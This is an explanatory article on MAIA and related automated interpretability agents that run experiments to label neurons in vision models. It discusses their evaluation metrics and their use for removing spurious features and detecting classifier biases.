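# MAIA and automated interpretability agents that run experiments on neural networks

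## Why let an agent run the experiments, and how MAIA runs them

MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, runs experiments on image-recognition models to find out what their internal parts respond to. Seven researchers at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) built it and presented it at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024). It reasons with GPT-4V, a general-purpose OpenAI model that takes in both text and images. Given a question about some part of another model, GPT-4V writes short programs that test the part on chosen images, reads the results, writes more programs, and finally returns a description in words. An interpretability agent is a language model that chooses, runs and reads experiments on another model in order to explain it.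 The pretrained model that does the agent's reasoning is called its backbone.

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A researcher might want to know whether an image classifier relies on race or gender, where it makes systematic errors, or how to change its training data to reduce those errors. MAIA automates part of the process researchers have usually followed to answer such questions, which is to form a hypothesis, design images to test it, look at the results and start again.

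### Neurons, exemplars and labels

A neural network consists of layers of numbered components called neurons, or units. Bau Lab's introductory page *Neuron Interpretation* defines a neuron as a unit that takes in values from several other units and outputs a single number. In the page's toy example, a neuron receives the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, multiplies them by its weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and adds the products to get 0.67. If the total were negative, the neuron would return zero. The number a neuron returns for an input is its activation, and a higher activation means a stronger response. In many image models, a neuron repeats its calculation at each position in the image, producing a map of activations. MAIA uses the highest value on the map as the neuron's activation for the whole image.

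Training adjusts a network's weights until the network performs well, but it doesn't assign each neuron a role, so researchers have to discover afterwards what a given neuron responds to. They usually start by running a large collection of real images through the network and keeping the few that activate the neuron most, called its dataset exemplars. Researchers use these images to choose a label, which is a short description of what the neuron responds to. If the exemplars all show wheels, "wheels" is a plausible label.

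Looking at exemplars by eye leaves most of the interpreting to people and cannot cover a whole network, as Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, pointed out. The automated methods of the time could only pick from a list of labels that researchers had fixed in advance, so they could not turn up anything unexpected. The alternative that Hernandez and colleagues proposed, MILAN, writes a free-form caption. From human descriptions of image regions they trained models of two probabilities: that of a description *d* given a set of exemplar regions *E*, and that of *d* in general. MILAN then searches for the description with the highest pointwise mutual information with the exemplars:

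log p(*d* | *E*) − log p(*d*)

The subtracted term penalises captions that would suit almost any set of pictures, and so favours specific ones such as "grass around animals". *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills et al., 2023) applied the approach to text, using GPT-4 to explain another language model's neurons. Both methods are forms of one-shot labelling, in which the explainer makes a single pass over data someone else selected, and no experiment follows.

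### The argument for an agent

The case that Rott Shaham and colleagues make for going further comes down to five premises, though they do not number them.

1. A label read off exemplars is a hypothesis about what makes the neuron respond.
2. Testing that hypothesis takes experiments, on inputs chosen to separate it from its rivals.
3. Human researchers cannot run those experiments on every neuron worth asking about.
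4. The standard experiments break down into a few operations that a program can call.
5. A vision-language model can choose among these operations, and read their results, well enough to improve on the first guess.

One reason to treat an exemplar label as only a hypothesis is that the same exemplars can fit several explanations. If every exemplar of a neuron shows a dog on a lawn, the neuron may respond to dogs, to grass, or only to the two together, and the exemplars can't distinguish between these possibilities. For empirical evidence, Rott Shaham and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2023), *Rigorously assessing natural language explanations of neurons*, for the finding that such labels are often imprecise, and unreliable as causal descriptions unless further experiments support them.

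This is why experiments are needed. If dogs in the photo collection nearly always stand on grass, more exemplars will have the same problem, so somebody has to find or make a picture of a dog indoors.

Whether people could do this by hand depends on how much work it takes. The MIT team gave eight interpretability researchers the same tools as MAIA and asked them to describe neurons. The researchers needed a median of seven interactions per neuron, and as many as 39 for difficult ones. Seven is not many for one neuron, but such models have millions of neurons, according to MIT CSAIL's news article on MAIA, *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*.

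The claim that a few operations suffice is also empirical, and MAIA is the main evidence for it. The claim is plausible for finding which images activate a neuron, but other questions about a network need other operations. Interpretability researchers already study what activates a neuron with a few procedures: collecting exemplars, generating test images, and altering them.

The last premise is that the model running the experiments is competent. It is the least secure of the five, and whether it holds can change with each new backbone model. The same MIT group had tested a version of it the year before.

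### A first agent, on functions with known answers

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Automated Interpretability Agent, a language model that investigates black-box functions, which it can run but not look inside. The researchers tested it on a benchmark of more than 2,000 such functions. They wrote the functions themselves, so they knew what each one did, whereas no one knows this in advance for real neurons. About a thousand are numeric and another thousand manipulate strings of letters. A smaller set imitates components of language models: "entity" functions score how closely a word relates to a hidden concept, and "relation" functions map one thing to another, such as a country to its capital. Some functions have added noise, some combine two simpler ones, and others fail on certain inputs, such as a country-to-capital function that doesn't work for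 Asia.

The agent's only tool is a command that runs the function on inputs the agent chooses. In one logged run with GPT-4 as the backbone, the hidden concept was road transport, and the agent tried four batches of words.

| Words tried | Clear or partial response | Next to none |
|---|---|---|
| cat, dog, fish, tree, car, house | car 0.9777 | all others, at most 0.0013 |
| love, hate, happiness, sadness, bicycle, airplane | bicycle 0.4149 | airplane 0.0014, others lower |
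| train, bus, boat, walking, running, swimming, lion, television | bus 0.9763, train 0.1294 | boat 0.0004, others at most 0.0018 |
| motorcycle, scooter, helicopter, submarine, spaceship | motorcycle 0.9519, scooter 0.5351 | helicopter 0.0011, submarine 0.0012 |

GPT-4 proposed transport as the concept after the second batch and narrowed it to ground transport after the third. Its final answer was that the function is selective for ground transportation vehicles. This is nearly right, and the batches were sensible, since a person would also try boats and helicopters next. But a train is a ground vehicle too, and its low score was the clue that the concept concerned roads. The mistake is partly excusable because the scores did not track the concept perfectly. A second language model, Vicuna-13B, computes them, and it gave only 0.41 to a bicycle, which does travel by road.

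A numeric run from the same paper went worse. The function stays near 9.7 for low inputs, drops steeply around 5.7 and stays near 0.7 after that. GPT-4 first tried widely spaced values, saw that the change lay between −50 and 50, and then tested every whole number in that interval. The readings were 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6, 1.23 at 7 and 0.76 at 8, but GPT-4's written description placed the drop between −6 and 0. It had designed the right experiment and then misread the result, so the two abilities that the fifth premise combines can occur separately.

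Schwettmann and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. When the agent wrote code to reproduce the function, they compared the code's output with the function's. When it wrote a description, they gave a separate evaluator model the description and three examples, only one of them from the function in question. The evaluator had to pick the match, so guessing scores about a third. They also ran a one-shot condition in the style of MILAN, in which the model received ten fixed inputs with their outputs and could not test any more. In a combined condition, the agent started from those ten inputs and then experimented. The success rates with GPT-4 were as follows.

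| Function type and scoring | Agent alone | One-shot, fixed inputs | Agent started from the fixed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric, code | 0.33 | – | – |
| Strings, code | 0.23 | – | – |
| Strings, description | 0.82 | – | – |
| Entities, description | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Relations, description | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, by the researchers' count. It tended to recover a function's overall behaviour but miss local detail, such as a small region where the function breaks its usual rule. This is a problem for auditing because, as Schwettmann and colleagues note, such a region in a real network could come from a bias in the training data. The gap between the string scores, 0.82 on the description test and 0.23 on the code test, fits the same pattern because only the description test allows small inaccuracies.

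The entity functions are the most informative test of whether experiments help, and one-shot labelling easily beat the agent on them. Experiments added nothing once the model had the fixed inputs. The comparison favoured one-shot labelling, though, because two of the ten inputs came from a list that people had compiled of words related to the hidden concept. An agent working alone had to find such words by chance, and it tended to start with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal little when the concept is arachnids or *The New York Times*. On relations, where success depends less on finding one relevant word, experiments raised the score from 0.74 to 0.92. Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that the agents searched too narrowly and that exemplars should be one of an agent's tools.

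The backbone model also mattered a lot. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, often made up the function's outputs without running it, and averaged 1.4 interactions per function to GPT-4's 4.1. All of these models are from 2023, so the success rates are dated. A stronger backbone does not guarantee that experiments will help, however. In *automating interpretability with agents*, a project from late 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne gave an agent tools for running causal experiments on features inside language models, and its explanations scored only about as well as those of Delphi, a standard automated pipeline. That could mean the agent was too weak, or that there is a ceiling on what such scores can measure. To test this, Parkhamchuk and Payne had expert interpretability researchers write explanations too.

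### MAIA's tools and loop

The 2023 agent could explore only through text. MAIA uses the same procedure but adds image tools, including exemplars, and a backbone model that can view the results directly.

GPT-4V starts with two documents. One is the specification of MAIA's API, which lists the functions that the programs GPT-4V writes may call, with examples of their use. The other is a prompt that states the task, such as describing one neuron. Only the prompt has to change for a new task.

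The API has two parts. The first, `System`, gives access to what is being studied. A program specifies a model, a layer and a neuron number, and can then pass any list of images to `system.neuron`. For each image, the call returns the activation and a masked copy that darkens everything except the region that drove the activation. The mask matters because a photograph contains many things, and the activation alone doesn't show which of them the neuron responded to. `System` works with a range of vision models without retraining, and it can also represent a model's output score for a class, such as "labrador", instead of a neuron.

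The second part, `Tools`, supplies images and helps with reading them:

- `dataset_exemplars` returns the 15 images from the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that activate the neuron most, with their activations and masks. MAIA often begins here.
- `text2image` generates pictures from written prompts with Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image generator. A program can request a scene that no photo collection is likely to hold, or the same object in several settings.
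- `edit_images` generates a picture and then alters it according to an instruction, using the editing model InstructPix2Pix. It returns the original and the edited version as a pair. The API tells GPT-4V to write "replace" and never "remove", because the editor often fails at deletions.
- `describe_images` and `summarize_images` send masked images to a fresh instance of GPT-4V, which describes each one or states what a group has in common.
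- `log_experiment` stores the results. Later experiments can draw only on what a program has logged.

The fresh instance guards against confirmation bias. By the fifth experiment, the main instance's context is full of its own hypotheses about, say, neckties, so it may describe a blurred patch of collar as a necktie. The fresh instance receives the images without that history. Rott Shaham and colleagues observed that MAIA used this tool when earlier hypotheses had failed or when the images showed a complicated mixture of things.

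The task prompt then sets out a loop of hypotheses and tests. GPT-4V summarises what the activating images share and lists several hypotheses, some general and some very specific, including the possibility that the neuron responds to two unrelated things. It writes a Python function to test them. MAIA executes the function and returns the activations and masked images, and GPT-4V revises its list and writes the next test. GPT-4V is instructed to continue until it has proved or disproved every hypothesis. It then gives a longer description and a short label, with "OR" between concepts if the neuron responds to more than one.

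Two rules in this set-up push the search towards high activations. After a program calls `dataset_exemplars`, the log includes an instruction to keep experimenting if the new images activate the neuron less than a threshold derived from the exemplars. This check is sensible, since a correct label ought to yield synthetic images that activate the neuron about as strongly as real ones. The other rule, in the prompt, is that GPT-4V should revise its hypotheses only when activations are higher than before. This is harder to defend, because a low activation on an image that should have worked is the best evidence against a hypothesis. Revising only after new highs makes it easy to settle too early on whatever the best single image happens to show.

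### A bow tie on a face

In one run that MIT CSAIL recounts, the user asked MAIA to describe a neuron in a vision model. MAIA retrieved the exemplars, which showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of chins and necks. GPT-4V listed three explanations that fit these images: facial expressions, chins and neckties. A one-shot method would have had to choose among them at this point, but MAIA tested each separately with generated and edited pictures. In one test, the neuron's activation rose when the editor added a bow tie to an image of a face.

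Such a test takes only a few lines in MAIA's format. The following program is an illustration and does not come from the run itself:

```python
def run_experiment(system, tools):
    images, titles = tools.edit_images(["portrait of a man"], ["give the man a bow tie"])
    activations, masked = system.neuron(images)
    notes = tools.describe_images(masked, titles)
    tools.log_experiment(activations, masked, titles, notes)
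```

The chin and the expression are present in both pictures, so neither can explain the rise. A natural next step is to keep the object and change the setting. Rott Shaham and colleagues give the example of a bow tie on a pet and on a child. If the activation stays high for the pet, a human face isn't necessary to produce it.

Rott Shaham told MIT CSAIL that this approach lets the team determine "the specific cause of the neuron's activity", which is correct for causes in the image. Let *a*(*x*) be the neuron's activation on an image *x*, and let *x*′ be the edited version. If the edit changed only the neckwear, then *a*(*x*′) − *a*(*x*) is the effect of the bow tie on the neuron's activation for that face. Exemplars can't provide this measurement because any two photographs differ in many ways. InstructPix2Pix sometimes changes more of the image than the instruction asked for, so a single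 pair is weak evidence, and a consistent difference over many pairs is much stronger.

Even a perfect edit changes only the network's input. The rise in activation doesn't show which earlier neurons detected the bow tie and passed the signal on, or whether any later layer uses the signal. To find out, a researcher has to intervene on the network itself, for example by ablation, which means setting the neuron's activation to zero and measuring how the model's output changes. *bridging the vlm and mech interp communities for multimodal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a feature that responds to pie. Without an ablation, a researcher can't tell whether the feature plays any part in the model's classifying a picture as pie. MAIA's `system.neuron` reads activations but cannot change them, so MAIA's labels are claims only about which images drive a neuron. A neuron with an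 accurate label may still contribute nothing to the model's decisions.

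## Describing neurons: how MAIA was tested and what it scored

Researchers can check a MAIA label on images that MAIA never saw. If the label is right, images that fit it should activate the neuron strongly, and unrelated images should not. The main test in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, called predictive evaluation, applies this check to three labels for the same neuron: one from MAIA, one from the one-shot captioner MILAN, and one from a human researcher.

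### Predictive evaluation

The test has four steps.

1. One instance of GPT-4 reads each label and writes seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron strongly, plus seven for neutral images that have nothing to do with the label. For "intricate masks", a positive prompt might be "A Venetian mask" and a neutral one "A red bus".
2. The prompts from all three labels go into one pool of 42.
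3. A second instance of GPT-4 takes each label in turn and picks the seven prompts in the pool that fit it best and the seven that fit it least.
4. DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator, draws the chosen prompts. The researchers record the neuron's average activation on the positive images and on the neutral ones.

Pooling the prompts is meant to expose incomplete labels. Suppose a neuron responds to both trains and dogs. MILAN's label is "trains", while MAIA and the human both write "trains OR dogs". If GPT-4 divides the prompts for the two-part labels evenly, the pool holds 14 prompts about trains, 7 about dogs and 21 neutral ones. For the label "trains", the second GPT-4 has to pick seven poor fits from the 28 prompts without a train, which include the seven about dogs. If it chose at random, it would pick 1.75 dog prompts on average. If the neuron's activation is 8 for trains and dogs and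 1 for everything else, the neutral average for "trains" would then be 2.75. It would have been 1 if the label had been tested only on its own prompts, and the test would not have shown that dogs were missing.

However, the penalty affects only the neutral average. The seven best fits for "trains" all show trains, so its positive average stays at 8, the same as the complete label's. Rott Shaham and colleagues rank the methods mainly by the positive average and report similar neutral averages across methods, so an incomplete label can be penalized less than the design suggests.

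### Results by layer

The MIT team sampled 100 neurons from each of three models: ResNet-152, trained to classify ImageNet photographs; DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels; and CLIP's image encoder, trained to match images with captions. The eight researchers who used MAIA's tools labelled a quarter of these neurons.

MAIA's labels had a higher positive average than MILAN's in all three models. They still did when Rott Shaham and colleagues normalised the activations by percentile, so a few neurons with unusually large outputs do not explain the difference. The figures for the last block of layers in ResNet-152 are typical of the cases where MAIA does well.

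| Source of the label | Positive images | Neutral images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIA | 7.10 | 1.74 | 5.36 |
| MILAN | 5.41 | 2.04 | 3.37 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 7.1 | 1.61 | 5.5 |
| Human researchers | 7.89 | 1.99 | 5.90 |

In the first block, MAIA scored 0.78 on positive images and 0.69 on neutral ones, and MILAN scored 0.82 and 0.73. The difference between positive and neutral scores is 0.09 for both methods, so neither method's labels predicted much. Early layers tend to respond to colours, edges and textures, which appear in a picture of a red bus as well as in a picture of a mask. Neurons in the late layers respond to things that have names, and MAIA's advantage over MILAN therefore comes from those layers.

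The paper's appendix adds another baseline, CLIP-Dissect, a one-shot method that uses CLIP to choose a label from a prepared list of concepts. It roughly tied with MAIA on ResNet-152 and on the CLIP encoder. The results on those two models therefore show that MAIA beats MILAN, but not that an agent that runs experiments beats one-shot labelling in general. In layer 9 of DINO, however, CLIP-Dissect's labels reached a positive average of only 0.81, compared with 6.31 for MAIA.

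The human researchers reached 8.64 in the same layer. They had the same tools, so their lead suggests that they chose better experiments or interpreted the results better. This conclusion is tentative because the human labels cover only about 25 neurons per model. If those were spread evenly over the five sampled parts of ResNet-152, each part would have five, and one unusual neuron could change its average substantially.

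### Neurons with known answers

Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 synthetic neurons whose behaviour they chose, so that they could check labels against a known answer, as *FIND* did with its functions. Each one combines Grounded DINO, which detects objects that match a piece of text, with SAM, which traces their outlines. (Grounded DINO is a different system from the DINO model above.) The synthetic neuron returns the outlined region as its mask and the detector's confidence as its activation, so MAIA can query it the same way it queries a real one.

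About half of these neurons respond to a single concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two concepts, such as trucks or trains. The rest are conditional. For example, one responds to a dog only if the picture also contains a leash. Experiments ought to help most with conditional neurons, since exemplars alone cannot show that the leash is necessary.

The team then asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which of two labels better matched the true concept. For the concept "tail", the choice might be between "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". Ten people judged each comparison.

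| Comparison | Share of choices for the first |
|---|---|
| MAIA against MILAN | 73% |
| Human researchers against MILAN | 83% |
| MAIA against human researchers | 53% |

MAIA's labels were clearly preferred to MILAN's, but the data don't support the paper's claim that they were also slightly preferred to the experts'. The experts labelled a quarter of the synthetic neurons, about 21, and with ten judgements on each, there were about 210 in total. Sampling error alone is then about seven percentage points in either direction, so 53% is indistinguishable from an even split. The paper's stated margin of 0.1 points is far too narrow. The percentages also combine the three kinds of neuron, so they don't show how often MAIA identified a condition such as the leash.

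Synthetic neurons cannot imitate every real neuron. Some real neurons detect edges, and others respond to a shape that unrelated objects share, such as the wheel-and-spoke pattern of flower petals and bicycle tyres. Grounded DINO cannot detect either. Rott Shaham and colleagues also checked by hand that the detector could reliably find every concept they used. Each synthetic neuron therefore has a short, correct label, which a real neuron may lack.

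### Which tools mattered

To find out how much each tool contributes, the MIT team ran MAIA with some tools missing or replaced, on the neurons that people had also labelled. MAIA had only dataset exemplars in one condition and only generated images in another. In a third, it had all its tools, but with DALL-E 3 in place of Stable Diffusion v1.5. The average activations on positive images were as follows.

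| Model | Exemplars only | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 | 3.56 | 4.64 |
| DINO | 1.48 | 1.98 | 1.88 |
| CLIP encoder | 2.34 | 3.62 | 4.34 |

The paper labels these columns only by image source. The middle column most likely shows results for the full MAIA with its usual generator, because the text compares DALL-E 3 with that set-up. If so, the table has no figures for MAIA without exemplars, which the text also describes as worse than the full system.

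On this reading, generated images helped on DINO and the CLIP encoder but hardly at all on ResNet-152, where the positive average rose from 3.53 to 3.56 and the neutral average improved slightly, falling from 1.54 to 1.33. GPT-4V could already achieve most of the ResNet-152 score from the exemplars alone, which fits with CLIP-Dissect's good result on the same model.

Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3 raised the positive average by 1.08 on ResNet-152 and by 0.72 on the CLIP encoder, but not on DINO. Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA is limited by the quality of its tools, not by its ability to use them. That conclusion looks too strong, because the human researchers clearly beat MAIA in some layers with the same tools. DALL-E 3 also generates the test images, so a MAIA equipped with it has already tried its hypotheses on images in the style of the test.

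Still, Rott Shaham and colleagues found that errors by the standard image tools sometimes led MAIA to a wrong label. Stable Diffusion v1.5 handles negatives badly, so a prompt for a flagpole without a flag may produce a flag. It also tends to attach attributes to the wrong object and to add or omit parts of a scene. The image editor, InstructPix2Pix, sometimes removes the wrong thing, and it struggles with unusual edits such as replacing a person with a vase. A low activation can therefore mean either that the hypothesis is wrong or that the image doesn't show what MAIA requested.

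### What the score rewards

Predictive evaluation measures a label's accuracy only relative to other labels. If a neuron responds to trains, dogs and umbrellas, but all three labels omit umbrellas, the pool will probably contain no umbrellas and every label will look complete. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the test is informative only if the competing labels lead to relevant prompts.

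The evaluation also uses GPT-4 at every stage. GPT-4V writes MAIA's labels, one GPT-4 turns labels into prompts, and another matches prompts to labels. A label in GPT-4's style may be easier for GPT-4 to match than one of MILAN's captions, even if both are equally accurate. The human labels lack that advantage and still did as well as MAIA's or better, which suggests that any such effect is not large.

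More fundamentally, the test is lenient towards labels that are too narrow, as are other metrics. *CoSy* (2024) proposed a general benchmark that uses an image generator to draw what a label describes, then compares the neuron's activations on those pictures with its activations on random natural photographs. The comparison gives two numbers. The mean activation difference (MAD) is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the spread of the activations on the random photographs. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a random photograph does.

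Suppose a neuron returns 1 for any dog and 0 for anything else. In a collection of 1,000 photographs, 500 show animals, including 100 dogs, and 10 of those dogs are corgis.

| Label | Average activation on images that fit | Correlation over all 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| corgis | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| dogs | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| animals | 0.2 | 0.33 |

Every picture of a corgi activates the neuron, so the average activation for "corgis" is as high as for the correct label. MAD and AUC would not distinguish the two labels either. MAIA's pool of prompts does little to solve this, because the second GPT-4 picks the prompts that fit a label least, and a red bus fits "corgis" worse than a poodle does.

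*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) turns this kind of example into two sanity checks, the Missing Labels Test and the Extra Labels Test, which probe whether a metric notices when a label covers too few or too many images. MAD and AUC fail, as do scores based only on the most activating images. The Pearson correlation passes. For a neuron with activation *a*ᵢ on image *i*, and a label with *c*ᵢ = 1 if it applies to the image and 0 if not, it is

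ρ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − μₐ)(*c*ᵢ − μ꜀) / (σₐσ꜀)

where *N* is the number of images, and μ and σ are the means and standard deviations. Here "corgis" loses heavily for the 90 dogs that activate the neuron without fitting the label.

### MAIA under a stricter metric

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, reran MAIA with GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, and scored its labels by correlation. They used late layers of two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16. They first used SigLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image, to decide which images each label applied to. Human raters then tested labels from the five best methods by marking the images in which the concept appeared. Each label needed two raters and 90 images. Most were images where the neuron was active and the label probably applied,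 and the study corrected for this uneven sampling. This design cut the study's cost from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

| Method | SigLIP, ResNet-50 | SigLIP, ViT-B-16 | Human raters, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.297 | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.134 | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.105 | 0.120 |
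| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.019 | not tested |

MAIA beats MILAN again, so that result holds with a different metric, backbone and research team. But the two highest-scoring methods pick labels from a prepared list and run no experiments. Linear Explanations, which normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, scored highest even though the comparison limited it to one concept per neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the weaker scores of the language-model methods to inconsistent quality and to overly specific labels, which come from looking only at high activations.

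MAIA's prompt encourages such labels by asking for the concepts that "maximally activate" the neuron and recommending "dogs running on the grass" over "dog". MAIA therefore scores lower on the correlation test partly because it follows its prompt, and a different prompt might raise its score. But a user who wants to know what a neuron does across ordinary images still gets a worse answer from MAIA than from a cheaper method.

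Several factors limit confidence in the ranking. Oikarinen and Weng, who wrote the study with two others, also created CLIP-Dissect and Linear Explanations. SigLIP supplied both the training labels for the winning version of Linear Explanations and the first-round scores, although that method still came first when the human ratings were combined without SigLIP's estimates. The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, and non-experts may judge simple labels more accurately than technical ones. Late layers of ImageNet classifiers also suit methods that use a list of common object names.

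### Cost and other backbones

The rerun cost about $65 for 100 neurons in ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 in ViT-B-16. About 10 of the ResNet-50 neurons and about 20 of the ViT-B-16 neurons needed a second run because the first produced no description. At 65 cents a neuron, labelling a million would cost $650,000, so at those prices MAIA was practical for neurons someone had already picked out, but not for surveying a whole network.

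Early free models weren't good enough to replace GPT-4V, though they would have removed much of that cost. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that the off-the-shelf alternatives they tried did much worse than GPT-4V. In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues tried three open models with between 7 and 19 billion parameters, including Llama 3.2 Vision. The models wrote code that would not run, lost track of the images when the prompt was long, and accepted only one image at a time.

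By October 2026, *AnyBottle* (2026) was using MAIA with vision-language models on local machines to label visual concepts. Its shortened prompt fits models with a context of 32,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments). The prompt calls for small experiments of one to three prompts or edits, and the agent must conclude after 25 rounds. Some of the concepts come from sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, each meant to respond to one thing. Oikarinen and colleagues had suggested that methods like MAIA might do better on such features because the highest activations describe them more completely.

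A small model can also run experiments if the procedure leaves it fewer decisions. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, in a fixed loop. The model receives a scoreboard of concepts with the neuron's average activation for each, and proposes a new concept. An image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them is added to the scoreboard. After ten rounds, the model suggests a broader concept that covers the top three. For one neuron, the best match in the starting list was "pool table", but the loop found that "weightlifting" produced a stronger response.

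On CoSy, LINE had a higher AUC than CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect on all six combinations of model and training data. On ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, for example, LINE scored 0.97 and the others at most 0.88. Part of that lead is expected, because LINE searches for labels whose generated pictures strongly activate the neuron, and CoSy scores labels in almost the same way. On a correlation measure, LINE scored highest on four of the six combinations, and Describe-and-Dissect, a one-shot method, scored highest on the other two. Zaigrajew and colleagues did not include MAIA in these comparisons, so the results don't show whether MAIA's freedom to design its own experiments justifies using more resources than a fixed loop.

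## Finding spurious features and biases, and checking the agent's conclusions

To put descriptions of neurons to practical use, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* includes an experiment in which MAIA's verdicts determine which neurons a classifier may use. This is meant to remove spurious features, which are cues, such as a background, that go with the right answer in the training data but not in general. For example, a classifier that recognises labradors partly by the snow around them will be less accurate on photos of labradors on a beach.

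### Repairing a dog classifier

The experiment uses Spawrious, a dataset of generated pictures of labradors, Welsh corgis, bulldogs and dachshunds. In the training images, each breed tends to appear against one kind of background, such as snow, jungle, desert or beach. The test images change the pairings, so a classifier that relies on backgrounds loses accuracy. The MIT team trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on 22,810 images and held back 2,534 with the same pairings for validation. The network's accuracy on the test images was 0.731.

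The network's final layer has 512 neurons. A classifier built on them gives each breed *k* a score for an image *x*,

*s*ₖ(*x*) = *b*ₖ + Σⱼ *w*ₖⱼ *a*ⱼ(*x*)

where *a*ⱼ(*x*) is the activation of neuron *j*, and then picks the breed with the highest score. If labradors usually stand in snow in the training data, a neuron that responds to snow will get a positive weight for "labrador". Leaving that neuron out of the sum stops the classifier from using it. The team chose which neurons to leave out in three steps.

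1. They fitted a sparse logistic regression, which adds a penalty proportional to Σ|*w*ₖⱼ| and so pushes many weights to exactly zero. They set the penalty so that 50 neurons kept non-zero weights.
2. MAIA ran experiments on each of the 50 and classed it as selective, meaning that it responds to one breed in any setting, or as spurious. It kept 22.
3. The team fitted a new logistic regression on those 22 neurons, without the penalty. They used the validation images, in which breeds and backgrounds still went together.

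MAIA's exemplars came from the same validation images, so they could not be used to tell whether a neuron responded to a breed or to its background. MAIA often generated images of all four breeds in different environments. When a neuron's exemplars all had the same background, MAIA tested whether the neuron depended on that background. Its prompt included an instruction to answer "spurious" when in doubt.

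| Neurons used | Number | Balanced data used? | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 512 | No | 0.731 |
| All 50 candidates | 50 | No | 0.779 |
| Random choice, average of 100 draws | 22 | No | 0.705 |
| Chosen by sparse regression | 22 | No | 0.757 |
| Chosen from MILAN's captions | 23 | No | 0.786 |
| Chosen from GPT-4V's captions | 23 | No | 0.690 |
| Chosen by MAIA | 22 | No | 0.837 |
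| Sparse regression, tuned penalty | 147 | Yes | 0.830 |
| Chosen by sparse regression | 22 | Yes | 0.865 |

MAIA's selection raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points over the original model. Sparse regression gained 4.8 of those points before MAIA examined any neurons, and MAIA added the other 5.8 by dropping 28 of the 50 candidates. Using fewer neurons does not explain the second gain, because the random draws and the 22 neurons chosen by sparse regression both did worse than the full 50. The random draws are the fairer comparison because the team fitted those classifiers without the penalty, as it did MAIA's. MAIA's selection beat the random draws' average by 13.2 points, and their reported spread was 5 points.

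The GPT-4V row tests whether MAIA's advantage comes from its backbone. GPT-4V captioned the neurons' exemplars as MILAN does, without running experiments, and the researchers picked neurons from the captions by hand. The resulting classifier did no better than the average random draw. With experiments, the same backbone reached 0.837, which suggests that MAIA's advantage came from the experiments and not just from GPT-4V's skill at reading images. This fits the argument for using an agent, since exemplars alone can't show whether a neuron responds to the dachshund or the snow.

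The evidence is still thin, because each caption row reports one selection for one network. MILAN's much older captioner scored almost ten points higher than GPT-4V. Part of this unexplained gap could be due to chance or to how the researchers turned captions into selections. MAIA also worked from an explicit definition of a selective neuron, so experimenting was not the only difference between the two GPT-4V conditions.

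The last two rows give the results of ordinary methods with 320 balanced images, in which breed and background are no longer correlated. With these images, a sparse regression on 22 neurons beat MAIA. MAIA's advantage is that nobody has to collect such images, although it creates something similar whenever it generates a corgi on a beach. A simpler method would be to have Stable Diffusion generate every breed in every environment and fit the sparse regression to those images. Rott Shaham and colleagues don't report that comparison, so the experiment supports using generated images more clearly than it supports using an agent.

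The conditions also favoured MAIA. Its prompt listed the four breeds and five possible environments (beach, desert, muddy park, jungle and snow) and defined a spurious neuron, but omitted which breed went with which background. The dataset came from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and MAIA generated its test images with v1.5, so the test images probably looked much like the network's training data. Someone auditing a medical classifier might have neither a list of likely cues nor a generator that could produce convincing scans.

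### Biases in ImageNet classes

In its second application, MAIA looks for biases in a classifier without a list of suspected cues. The MIT team connected `System` to the output score for one class of ResNet-152, the ImageNet classifier from the neuron tests. In the prompt, the team named the class and asked MAIA to find settings where the score is relatively low even though the object is present, and cases where only part of the class gets high scores. They suggested gender, ethnicity, context and breed as possible kinds of bias.

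For the class "labrador retriever", MAIA found that the classifier was likely to mislabel black labradors, which MIT CSAIL describes as a sign of bias towards yellow ones. For "flagpole", MAIA found that the classifier behaved uniformly across the test images.

On the project page for *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham and colleagues call this a preliminary demonstration. They do not estimate how many of the biases MAIA reports are real, or how many real ones it misses. The classifier can score a black labrador lower than a yellow one and still rank "labrador retriever" first, so a low score isn't necessarily an error. To confirm the finding, a researcher could compare the classifier's error rates on real photographs of black and yellow labradors.

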